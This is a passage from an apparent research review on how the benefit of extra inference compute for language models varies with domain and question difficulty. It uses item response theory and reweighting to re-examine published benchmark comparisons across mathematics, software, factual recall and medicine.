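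The contrast between the competitions also depends on the model. QwQ showed a similar pattern, losing 0.6 points on the AMC and gaining 6.9 on AIME 2025. Two models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output gained less than 2 points on each of the three competitions, though their starting AIME scores were close to Qwen's. Room for improvement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a large gain.

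*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model chooses its reasoning tools and search strategy for each problem, and a verifier selects among ten runs. On MATH-500, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.8% to 65.4%. The improvement was strong on levels 1 to 4 of the benchmark's five-level difficulty scale and weaker on level 5. Bilal and colleagues attribute the weaker gains to the verifier, which more often selected plausible but wrong solutions on the hardest problems.

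The gains on harder benchmarks have been described as several-fold, and Llama's score on AIME 2024 did triple, from 3.3% to 10.0%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so Llama answered three correctly instead of one. A ratio can make the return on hard problems look large even when few additional problems are solved.

Researchers can also control difficulty by building the problems themselves. The basic task in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) is to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a very long list of random words. GPT-5.4 at high effort found them in 62% of cases with at most 16,000 output tokens, and in 92% with 128,000.

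Jain and Velingker then used shorter words, so that a prompt of the same length in tokens held about 60,000 words instead of 26,000. With the same 128,000-token limit, the success rate fell to 10%. The task and its rule stayed the same, and only the number of places to look increased. More output tokens improved scores on the harder versions of the task too, but those versions scored lower than the basic one at every budget.

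### Why the studies disagree about the hardest problems

Snell and colleagues found almost no return to extra compute on the hardest problems, Wunderlich and colleagues found the largest return there, and Xiao and colleagues found a large return for only some models. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as hard. Qwen3-32B already solved 57.5% of AIME 2025 with ordinary reasoning, so the hardest benchmark in the study that tested it was only moderately difficult for that model. The hardest fifth of MATH was much harder for PaLM 2-S*.

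A group of hard problems with pass rates below 25% may include some that a model solves one time in five and others that it solves one time in a thousand. With a perfect checker, ten attempts per problem would solve 89% of the first kind and 1% of the second. The group's average return depends mostly on how many problems of each kind it contains, so two studies with the same threshold can get opposite results.

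The size of the budget matters for the same reason. Even 256 attempts, the largest search budget that Snell and colleagues used, would probably not solve a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000. In Jain and Velingker's tests, models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens. But when Jain and Velingker raised the limit to 64,000 tokens for five problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 had run out, the model either ran out again or wrote more than 50,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

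On problems without a checker, the return also depends on whether the method can recognise a correct answer. Liu and colleagues found that coverage on AIME 2024 rose a lot with the budget, while the accuracy of answers chosen with a verifier rose only moderately. On AIME 2025, majority voting with Qwen3-32B used eight times as many tokens as a single answer, and accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.3%. Xiao and colleagues' method reached 71.3% on the same problems with half as many tokens as voting. A study that tried only voting would have found no return to compute on these problems.

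Models differ in how well they use long reasoning. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long answers from eight models on AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, using only questions for which a model had produced both kinds. On the harder half of the questions, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in its short answers, at 61% compared with 48% for long ones. On the easier half, short answers were more accurate for every model.

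Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' reinforcement learning explains the difference, since some training methods favour short answers. Their comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that sets the budget, because answer length was left to the models. A long answer may be a sign that a model was already failing to solve the problem, in which case cutting the answer short would not have made it right.

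## Putting domains on a common scale of difficulty

The hardest problems in one mathematics study can be only moderately hard in another, and the mismatch may be even larger between domains. To compare returns to inference compute at equal difficulty, a researcher has to use the same mix of easy and hard questions in both domains. Matching the mix takes only arithmetic, but it is much harder to make sure that a given level of difficulty means the same thing in mathematics as in medicine.

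### Giving both domains the same mix

Suppose extra compute raises a model's scores in two domains by the following amounts.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in domain A | 2 points | 20 points | 4 points |
| Share of A's questions | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Gain in domain B | 2 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Share of B's questions | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The gain on A's benchmark is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 points, and the same calculation gives 8.4 points for B. If each level counts for a third of the total, the order reverses, and A gains 8.7 points while B gains 6.0. A gains less on its own benchmark because the benchmark has few medium questions, where compute helps A the most.

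Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with different age structures. They apply each country's death rate at each age to one standard population. In the example, no standard mix can put B ahead, because A gains at least as much as B at every level of difficulty.

If B gained 14 points on hard questions instead of 4, the choice of weights would determine which domain appeared to benefit more. Equal weights would put B ahead by 9.3 points to 8.7, while B's own mix would put A ahead by 13.2 to 10.4. The gains at each difficulty level would then be more informative than any total.

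### How item response theory estimates difficulty

The failure rate across many models is a poor measure of difficulty if different models took the two tests, since questions look easy when only strong models have tried them. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In its one-parameter version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

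where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability is 2 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and one that is 2 units below does so 12% of the time. The estimation works roughly as follows:

1. Record which models answered which questions correctly. Some combinations can be missing.
2. Start with a guess for every θ and b, and use the formula to calculate how probable the recorded answers are.
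3. Adjust the guesses until the recorded answers are as probable as possible.
4. Choose a zero point, such as the average ability, because adding the same number to every θ and b changes nothing.

In this version, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. If two models answer the same question, b cancels out, so their log-odds differ by the difference in their abilities, whichever question it is. The method can therefore compare models that answered different questions.

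The two-parameter version multiplies θ − b by a, the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and its ability then rises by 0.5. Its score rises to 73% if a = 2 but only to 56% if a = 0.5. Benchmarks from two domains can therefore show different gains from the same improvement in ability, even if they are equally difficult.

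In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to 192 language models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold between questions within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter version of the model on all eight.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter version, which also gives each question its own floor c and ceiling d:

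probability of a correct answer = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

### Compute budgets as test-takers

To study test-time scaling, a researcher can enter the same model at low, medium and high effort as three separate test-takers. Each question keeps a single difficulty, so the return to compute is the shift in ability:

return = θ(high effort) − θ(low effort).

Like an equal change in log-odds, one shift in ability can produce very different gains in percentage points, depending on where the model starts.

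*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) applied this method to 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. Of its 53 test-takers, 35 were versions of 11 models at different effort levels. Raising effort from low to high increased the ability of Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92, while raising it from high to extra-high increased that of GPT 5.4 Pro by only 0.012, well within the margin of error. The problems had been private until then, so leaked answers cannot explain these results.

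Patel and colleagues then kept the question parameters fixed and estimated ability separately for each category of problem. Going from medium to high effort raised estimated ability by an average of 0.26 in logical reasoning and 0.22 in quantitative reasoning, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 in world knowledge and in spatial and intuitive problems. Ability on spatial and intuitive problems had risen the most with the previous increase in effort, by 0.42, so the later gain was probably small because the benefit had already levelled off.

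Easy knowledge questions are unlikely to explain the gap between logic and world knowledge, since both categories were among the harder ones. However, most GIM problems need several skills at once and few depend on obscure facts, so they are a weak test of factual recall.

The method also requires a decision about how to treat runs that return no usable answer. GPT 5.4 at extra-high effort returned no usable answer 2.3% of the time, which pulled its raw average below its score at high effort. Patel and colleagues treated these answers as missing data, and the estimated abilities were then in the expected order. This is reasonable when a server fails, but when a model runs out of tokens, the budget caused the failure, and excluding it would overstate what the model can do within that budget.

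### When one ability is not enough

An item response model that gives each test-taker a single ability, θ, across all domains cannot show that compute helps more in one domain than in another. It assumes that extra compute changes ability by the same amount in every domain, so a real difference can appear only as a poor fit to the data.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a single ability scale hid a decline during training. Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is known to fall as training proceeds. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to the questions that followed the general trend. A single scale could similarly hide a domain where extra inference compute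 harms performance.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested directly whether one ability is enough. They used 1,040 planning questions of eight types and entered each model under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and working as an agent that keeps notes in files. In the version that fitted best, a model needs two abilities at once, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other:

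probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as working out which actions are possible and what they would change, and the second as working out which situations could ever be reached. The table shows how the conditions changed each ability relative to direct answers.

| Condition | Actions and their effects | Reachable situations |
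|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with notes in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

A fit with a single ability would have combined these opposite changes into one return to compute. The questions all belong to the same domain, so sorting questions by domain may be too coarse to separate those that benefit from compute from those that do not.

The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate. The two-ability version correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fit, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version, but the comparison had only 27 test-takers (nine models, each under three conditions). The second ability's flatness could also be partly a floor effect. The agent version of Qwen3.5-27B answered only 1% of questions correctly in the quarter that required this ability most, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

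### What links the scales of two domains

Estimating ability separately for each domain produces scales with no common unit. Doubling every θ and b in one domain and halving every a leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. A shift of 0.6 in mathematics and one of 0.3 in medicine could therefore be the same improvement on different scales.

Exam boards link two versions of a test by including some of the same questions in both. This method is hard to apply across domains because few questions test mathematics and medicine equally.

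It is easier to put two domains on a common scale by giving the same models both tests. Zhou and colleagues jointly fitted 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and general knowledge, using 12 models that had been tested on all of them. A researcher who estimates a separate ability for each domain could set the average and spread of the shared models' abilities to be equal in both domains.

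That link assumes that the models' abilities vary equally in each domain. Suppose their abilities have a standard deviation of 2 in mathematics and 1 in medicine, and extra compute adds 1 to a model's log-odds in both. Rescaling both standard deviations to 1 makes the return 0.5 in mathematics and 1.0 in medicine, so the link creates a difference between the domains that wasn't there before.

An outside measure of difficulty avoids this assumption. *BRIDGE* fits the two-parameter model to several benchmarks at once and compares the estimated difficulties with the time people need for 170 software and AI research tasks. The logarithm of human time rises steadily with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. On this scale, extra compute that raises a model's ability by 0.85 doubles the length of the tasks that the model can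 complete half the time.

The link between difficulty and human time held fairly well on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where 92.3% of predicted times were within a factor of two of the real ones. But hacking is similar to the software tasks that set the scale. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty for factual questions, because a doctor might answer one in seconds that would take someone else hours of reading. *BRIDGE* suggests adding information about the knowledge a task requires before extending the method to knowledge-intensive tests.

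Rescaling difficulties within each benchmark does not put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose the questions on one benchmark range in difficulty from −3 to 1 and those on another from 0 to 6. After each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a question at 0.5 has a true difficulty of −1 on the first benchmark and 3 on the second. A model with an ability of 1 would get the first question right 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time.

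The rescaled values also depend on the easiest and hardest questions. Adding one question of difficulty 5 to the first benchmark would move the question at 0.5 down to 0.25, even though that question hadn't changed. The difficulties that Sun, Yu and colleagues published for 25 benchmarks are rescaled in this way. The same 12 models took all the benchmarks that don't involve agents, so researchers could in principle link those scales before rescaling them.

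### When difficulty is part of a domain's effect

The main objection to all of this is that difficulty may be one of the ways in which a domain affects the return to compute. Reweighting treats the difficulty mix as an accident of which test the researcher chose. But the domain itself may also act through difficulty:

domain → reasons why its questions are hard → measured return

Difficulty can be part of how a domain affects the return on extra thinking. If medical questions are hard because the model lacks the facts, and extra thinking cannot supply them, a low return on those questions is a real feature of medicine. A researcher who gives medicine and another domain the same mix of pass rates may remove part of that effect from the comparison.

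Matching can also pair questions that have little in common. A model may solve each of two questions 10% of the time, but fail one because it lacks a fact and the other because it stops searching too early. The reason for failure does not affect coverage from repeated attempts, but it can greatly affect the gain from longer reasoning.

In the planning results, step-by-step reasoning added 1.81 to the first ability in the two-ability formula. On a question where the first factor is 10% and the second is close to 100%, this would raise the pass rate from 10% to 40%. If the two factors were reversed, step-by-step reasoning would lower the pass rate from 10% to 7%. A single difficulty scale would treat these questions alike because they look equally hard before the extra compute. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the related concern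 that, even after accounting for ability, success on one question may help predict success on another because both depend on some further factor.

Experiments can show why a question is hard by giving the model information it may lack. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of everything reachable in a planning problem, and its accuracy on one type of question rose from about 55% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly. So the model could use the list but could not reliably make one. Giving a model the relevant facts for a medical question would similarly show whether it lacked knowledge or reasoning.

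Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on the research question. Testing whether extra compute works better in mathematics than in medicine on problems that are currently equally hard for a model requires the same mix of difficulty in both domains, ideally with questions matched by cause of failure as well as by pass rate.

Someone else might ask how much extra compute would improve a model's performance on the work people do in each domain. That estimate would need to weight easy, medium and hard tasks by their shares of the domain's real work, which may differ from their shares of its benchmark. If many real medical questions depend on facts that the model lacks, for example, that is a good reason to expect a small gain in medicine.

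Both answers can be correct even if they favor different domains. If the two benchmarks in the first example matched real work, compute would help more with actual work in B (8.4 points, against 5.8 in A) and more at equal difficulty in A (8.7 points, against 6.0 in B). If the benchmarks' mixes of difficulty were accidental, neither question could be answered from the raw figures.

### Practical limits

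Reweighting works only at difficulty levels where both domains have questions. If one benchmark has no hard questions, reweighting cannot provide an estimate of the gain on them. Zhou and colleagues found that question difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0 on their 11 benchmarks, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Nearly every question was easy for those models, so the benchmarks provided little evidence about returns on medium or hard ones.

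Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no model has solved all receive essentially the same maximum difficulty. An unsolved medical question may be much further beyond the models' reach than an unsolved mathematics problem, but the difference would not show up in the data. *BRIDGE* leaves out hacking tasks that no model solved, because their estimated difficulties would be unreliable.

Small sample sizes are another problem. If a researcher divides the 30 problems of an AIME exam into three groups of ten and weights the groups equally, one additional correct answer raises the total by 3.3 points, which is more than the 2.7 points that separated A and B after reweighting.

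The number of models tested also matters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly split their models in half and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Most studies of test-time scaling include far fewer than 192 models.

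The order of difficulty can also change with the compute budget. Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly 60% of the time at any effort level, and a long calculation 20% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort. The calculation is harder than the factual question at low effort and easier at high effort. The one-parameter model cannot represent this reversal with a single difficulty per question.

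The measured return to compute depends on the budget used to define the difficulty groups. If the researcher measures difficulty at low effort, questions that the model solves only at high effort count as hard, and the hard group shows a large return. If the researcher measures it at high effort, those questions count as easy, and the hard group consists mostly of questions on which extra compute did not help. Measuring difficulty at the lowest budget, in separate runs, and using the same rule in every domain at least keeps the comparison consistent.

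Researchers have only partial control even over the budget. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) stresses that a language model determines how long it reasons, and the paper uses that length alongside correctness to estimate ability. In the GIM results, tokens per problem grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. The same change in effort setting may therefore add different amounts of compute in two domains, so a comparison of ability shifts also needs to include the increase in tokens for each domain.

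## Published comparisons of domains, re-examined

Much of the evidence that inference compute helps more in some domains than in others comes from three studies. In 2025, Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft compared eight reasoning tasks, and Zhao and colleagues tested models on factual questions. In 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured scaling curves on seven benchmarks. None of the three studies uses a common difficulty scale for its tasks, so their conclusions need checking against the difficulty mix, the limits of each test and the rules the models worked under.

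### Physics, chemistry and biology questions

Balachandran and colleagues tested nine models on their eight tasks. Four were conventional models such as GPT-4o, which write brief reasoning, and five were reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included competition mathematics, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and several kinds of puzzles that a program can generate.

Balachandran and colleagues conclude that inference-time scaling does not benefit all domains equally, and much of their evidence comes from GPQA Diamond. The reasoning models scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry and biology, even though they wrote more tokens on the chemistry and biology questions. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics problems often need several simple mathematical steps, while the other two subjects depend more on knowledge.

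That may be right, but these figures are scores, and the return to compute is the change in score as compute increases. If a conventional model scored 60% in physics and 35% in chemistry, and a reasoning model scored 85% and 60%, the gain would be 25 points in both subjects. The token counts don't help either, since reasoning models tend to write more on questions that are harder for them. GPQA Diamond has no difficulty ratings, so its chemistry questions may simply be harder. It also has only 19 biology questions, so one more correct answer there adds about 5 points.

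The study does compare different amounts of compute. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o's best of five answers came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average, while on a route-planning puzzle the gap was almost 35 points. Balachandran and colleagues infer that even a conventional model is very likely to produce a science answer as accurate as the best reasoning model's. But GPQA questions have four options, and five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time. The best reasoning models averaged 76% to 78%, so the question format alone could produce the small gap on GPQA.

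### Puzzles with built-in difficulty

The generated puzzles are better evidence, because their makers set the difficulty. In 3SAT, a model has to assign true or false to up to 15 variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), it has to find the shortest route through 6 to 13 cities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, solved about 13% of the problems in each set. The best reasoning model, o3-mini, solved 96% of the 3SAT problems and 56% of the TSP problems.

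These gaps of 83 and 43 points can't be attributed to compute alone, because o3-mini was also trained differently. Equal starting scores also don't guarantee the same mix of easy and hard problems. But 3SAT and TSP are both abstract search puzzles for which no known method is fast on large cases, and few people would put them in different domains. The difference between their gaps is larger than the difference between physics and chemistry that led to the claim about domains.

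Problem size mattered even more within TSP. When GPT-4o made many attempts at each problem, its success rate on small graphs rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's, but it hardly improved on large graphs. A researcher who had used only one of these two sets would have reported either a 53-point gain from extra compute on TSP or almost none.

Calendar planning problems are harder when fewer time slots meet all the constraints. The reasoning models used more tokens as these problems got harder, and their accuracy held up fairly well. On TSP, their token use levelled off after about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, and accuracy fell much faster. Some of the drop on large TSP problems may therefore come from models not using more compute, rather than from additional compute not helping.

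Gains also varied within mathematics. On Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, the reasoning models outperformed conventional ones by more in number theory and algebra than in geometry and discrete mathematics.

### Factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and concluded that longer reasoning barely helps with factual questions. They used random samples of 800 questions from SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people want to look up. They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which require combining several facts. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

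Zhao and colleagues sampled questions at random, so they did not pick out questions with flat curves. But they chose challenging benchmarks and did not group the questions by difficulty.

Scores started low, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the flat curves. The table shows accuracy with thinking off (or at GPT-5's minimal setting) and with a small amount of thinking.

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
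|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

GPT-5 made its large gains with fewer than 700 reasoning tokens per question. Going from low to medium effort then added only 3 to 5 points on FRAMES, and high effort added nothing, although the number of tokens more than doubled. So the claim of almost no gain holds only for the later part of the curve.

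Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure, which accounts for some of the early gain. With minimal thinking, GPT-5 declined 75% of the FRAMES questions. But with more thinking, its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% to 81%. The later plateau depends less on this instruction, since even without it, GPT-5 and o3-mini gained almost nothing on SimpleQA from longer reasoning.

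SimpleQA and FRAMES both rely on stored facts, but the average gain across the six models was about 19 points on FRAMES and 7 on SimpleQA. GPT-5 started lower on FRAMES and gained more than twice as much there as on SimpleQA. Its abstentions exaggerate the gap, but the Qwen models show the same pattern, gaining about 9 points on FRAMES and none on SimpleQA. The size of the gain seems to depend more on whether a question requires combining facts than on whether it is about facts.

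### Recall studies from 2026

Later work found that thinking improves recall, including recall of single facts. Calderon and colleagues come closest to an analysis by difficulty, because they compare rare facts with popular ones and include only facts the model has stored. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts from 63.3% to 83.4% and of popular facts from 84.6% to 95.9%.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. Thinking did raise accuracy more on rare facts (20.1 percentage points) than on popular ones (11.3), but it removed a smaller share of the errors on rare facts (55% versus 73%). Which group benefits more therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as the share of errors removed.

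Gekhman and colleagues offer a reason for the early plateau. When they replaced the model's reasoning with filler text, performance on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, improved up to 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined steadily up to 16,384. They also listed the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the list with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. If recall needs only a few related facts, a model can get most of the benefit early.

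One small result reverses the usual order of domains. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tests the effect of adding "think step-by-step" to prompts for reasoning models. The cue raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions but did not help on MATH. Ma and Hewitt suggest that training has already taught these models to reason well about mathematics without the cue. MATH is also close to saturation for many current models.

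None of these studies compares recall questions with mathematics problems that have the same pass rate. They show that thinking can help a model answer recall questions, but not whether it helps as much as it does on equally hard mathematics problems.

### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison across domains. Their main experiment ran six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks with the same agent software. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. Two cybersecurity benchmarks came from earlier experiments with similar rules.

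The researchers let models use more compute by raising the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, replacing the older parts of long runs with summaries, and allowing up to 999 submissions. A run counts as successful from its first correct submission, even if the model later switches to a wrong answer. The curves therefore measure something closer to coverage than to final-answer accuracy.

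The study reports how much the average score rose between each benchmark's usual published budget and the new cap. The cap is 625 times the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but only 1.4 times on Terminal-Bench. The last two columns below are recalculated and do not appear in the study. They show how many tenfold increases each budget increase equals, and the score gain per tenfold increase.

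| Benchmark | Domain | Usual budget and cap (tokens) | Reported gain (points) | Tenfold increases | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1M to 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 1.00 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | software | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64K to 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.89 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software | 16M to 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
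| HealthBench | medicine | 16K to 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 2.80 | 0.1 |

The slopes do not support the conclusion, suggested by the reported gains, that software benefits little from extra compute and mathematics a lot. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro have almost the same accuracy at the cap, 66% and 67%, but their slopes differ by about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slopes for Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath differ by only 2.5 points.

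Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points would not change the order of the benchmarks. In log-odds, the gain per tenfold increase is about 0.48 on FrontierMath, 0.41 on Terminal-Bench, 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.04 on SWE-Bench Pro. The average scores on all four lie between 30% and 67%, where the two scales largely agree.

### How far to trust the slopes

The curves are not straight, and the slopes come from different parts of them. Terminal-Bench's slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in tokens is extrapolated from about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a full tenfold increase would add less if the curve flattens soon after 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models without feedback levelled off before the cap, so the average slope of 6.3 combines a steeper rise with a flat stretch.

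The margins are also wide, and they appear to describe the spread between models. If they are standard deviations across six models, the standard error of the Terminal-Bench slope is about 3 points, and the difference between it and the SWE-Bench Pro slope is probably real. If they are standard errors, the difference could be due to chance. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks in this experiment, so its gain amounts to 1.4 tasks. These tasks come from the public part of the benchmark, and newer models may have trained on them.

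The slopes also depend on which tokens are counted. The curves count everything a model reads and writes, including earlier text that it rereads at each turn. Suppose that output makes up nearly all the tokens in a 64,000-token run on Humanity's Last Exam, but only a tenth of those in a 5-million-token run. Output would then have grown about 8-fold instead of 78-fold, and the slope would be about 13 points per tenfold increase in output, which is higher than FrontierMath's slope in total tokens.

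The mix of easy and hard tasks may explain much of the contrast between the two software benchmarks. Every model solved the same 71 of 100 tasks in at least two runs on SWE-Bench Pro, and the same 50 of 86 on Terminal-Bench. If the models solved these tasks 90% of the time, their average pass rate on the remaining tasks would be about 12% on SWE-Bench Pro and 32% on Terminal-Bench. SWE-Bench Pro would then consist mostly of tasks that models solve either reliably or hardly ever, and extra compute does little to raise scores on such tasks. Faulty tests that reject working solutions could produce the same pattern.

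McFadyen and colleagues analyse difficulty mainly to compare older and newer models. They do not report the return to compute separately for easy and hard tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

### Why HealthBench stayed flat

A curve can level off because the task is too hard for the model or because little of the task remains. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the 32 steps. HealthBench fits neither case, since its scores stayed far from both 0 and 1 and no run with feedback earned full marks on any question.

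McFadyen and colleagues say the models may lack medical knowledge that more thinking cannot supply, but their experiment does not test this possibility.

A limit in the grading is at least as plausible an explanation. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met them. Newer models scored higher than older ones on the other benchmarks, but on HealthBench the rank correlation between release date and score at the cap was 0.07, compared with 0.87 on FrontierMath. Either the models' medical ability hardly improved between May 2025 and March 2026, or this combination of test and grader could not detect the improvement.

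The stopping rule could explain the flat line on HealthBench more simply. A separate model ended a run when it judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. This ended every run without feedback and 99.5% of those with it, so almost none reached the cap of 10 million tokens. The flat line therefore cannot show what 10 million tokens would achieve, though it does suggest that the models soon ran out of different answers.

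Runs on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro also ended mostly through repetition, in 94% and 92% of cases without feedback. On Terminal-Bench only 66% did. The rest were still working when they ran out of tokens, which is one reason to expect a rising curve there. The repetition rule may have been stricter in some domains than in others, because a model judged whether two answers meant the same. It might have judged two pieces of medical advice equivalent more readily than two programs.

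The comparison also misses an early gain because it starts at 16,000 tokens, by which point all six models had levelled off. When repeated submissions were allowed, the share of HealthBench runs that beat the median score of 0.38 rose by 14 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain came within three submissions.

### Many attempts instead of one long run

McFadyen and colleagues also split each token budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The table compares the gain from splitting the budget with the slopes and with the gain from repeated submissions within a run.

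| Benchmark | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten parallel runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 9.2 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.0 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

FrontierMath gains the most in the first column and the least in the other two. HealthBench goes from last place to first. A ranking of domains by their gains from compute therefore depends on how the models use it.

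The parallel comparison gives each method the same total token limit, but the methods probably did not use the same amount of compute. A single run on Humanity's Last Exam usually stopped for repeating itself long before its limit of 5 million tokens, so ten runs limited to 500,000 tokens each could together use far more. Part of the 18.9-point gain may therefore come from the extra compute rather than from running in parallel.

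Grading errors cannot explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. When McFadyen and colleagues used two stronger models to recheck a sample of GPT-4o-mini's grades, they found that it had marked only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers as correct. It had also marked 12% of the correct answers as wrong, which lowers the maximum achievable score.

HealthBench's gain is much less certain. GPT-4o-mini's scores differed from the stronger judges' agreed scores with a standard deviation of 0.24. The method counts the best of ten runs, so it favours errors that raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often, but that would apply only to an average. If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer with a true score of 0.30 would pass the threshold of 0.38 about 37% of the time. If they are also independent, at least one of ten such answers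 would pass 99% of the time. The real errors cluster on particular questions, so the effect is smaller, but it could still account for much of the 28 points.

Newer models generally gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Splitting the budget can lower scores when each attempt needs a lot of work before it makes progress.

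### Checking and revising as a rival explanation

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the domain matters less than whether a task lets a model search further, use tools, and check and revise its work. FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks offer many opportunities to do this, while HealthBench offers few because the models had no tools and no reliable way to test an answer.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments that vary only the feedback models receive. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right. The questions and models were the same, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. Some of the gain may come from repeated guessing, though, because a model told that its answer is wrong can try the next most plausible one.

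Zhao and colleagues' experiment with search is similar. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens made no difference. Search provides both new information and a way to check answers, so we can't tell from this result which of the two made more reasoning useful. Accuracy without search may also have started too low for a small improvement to show.

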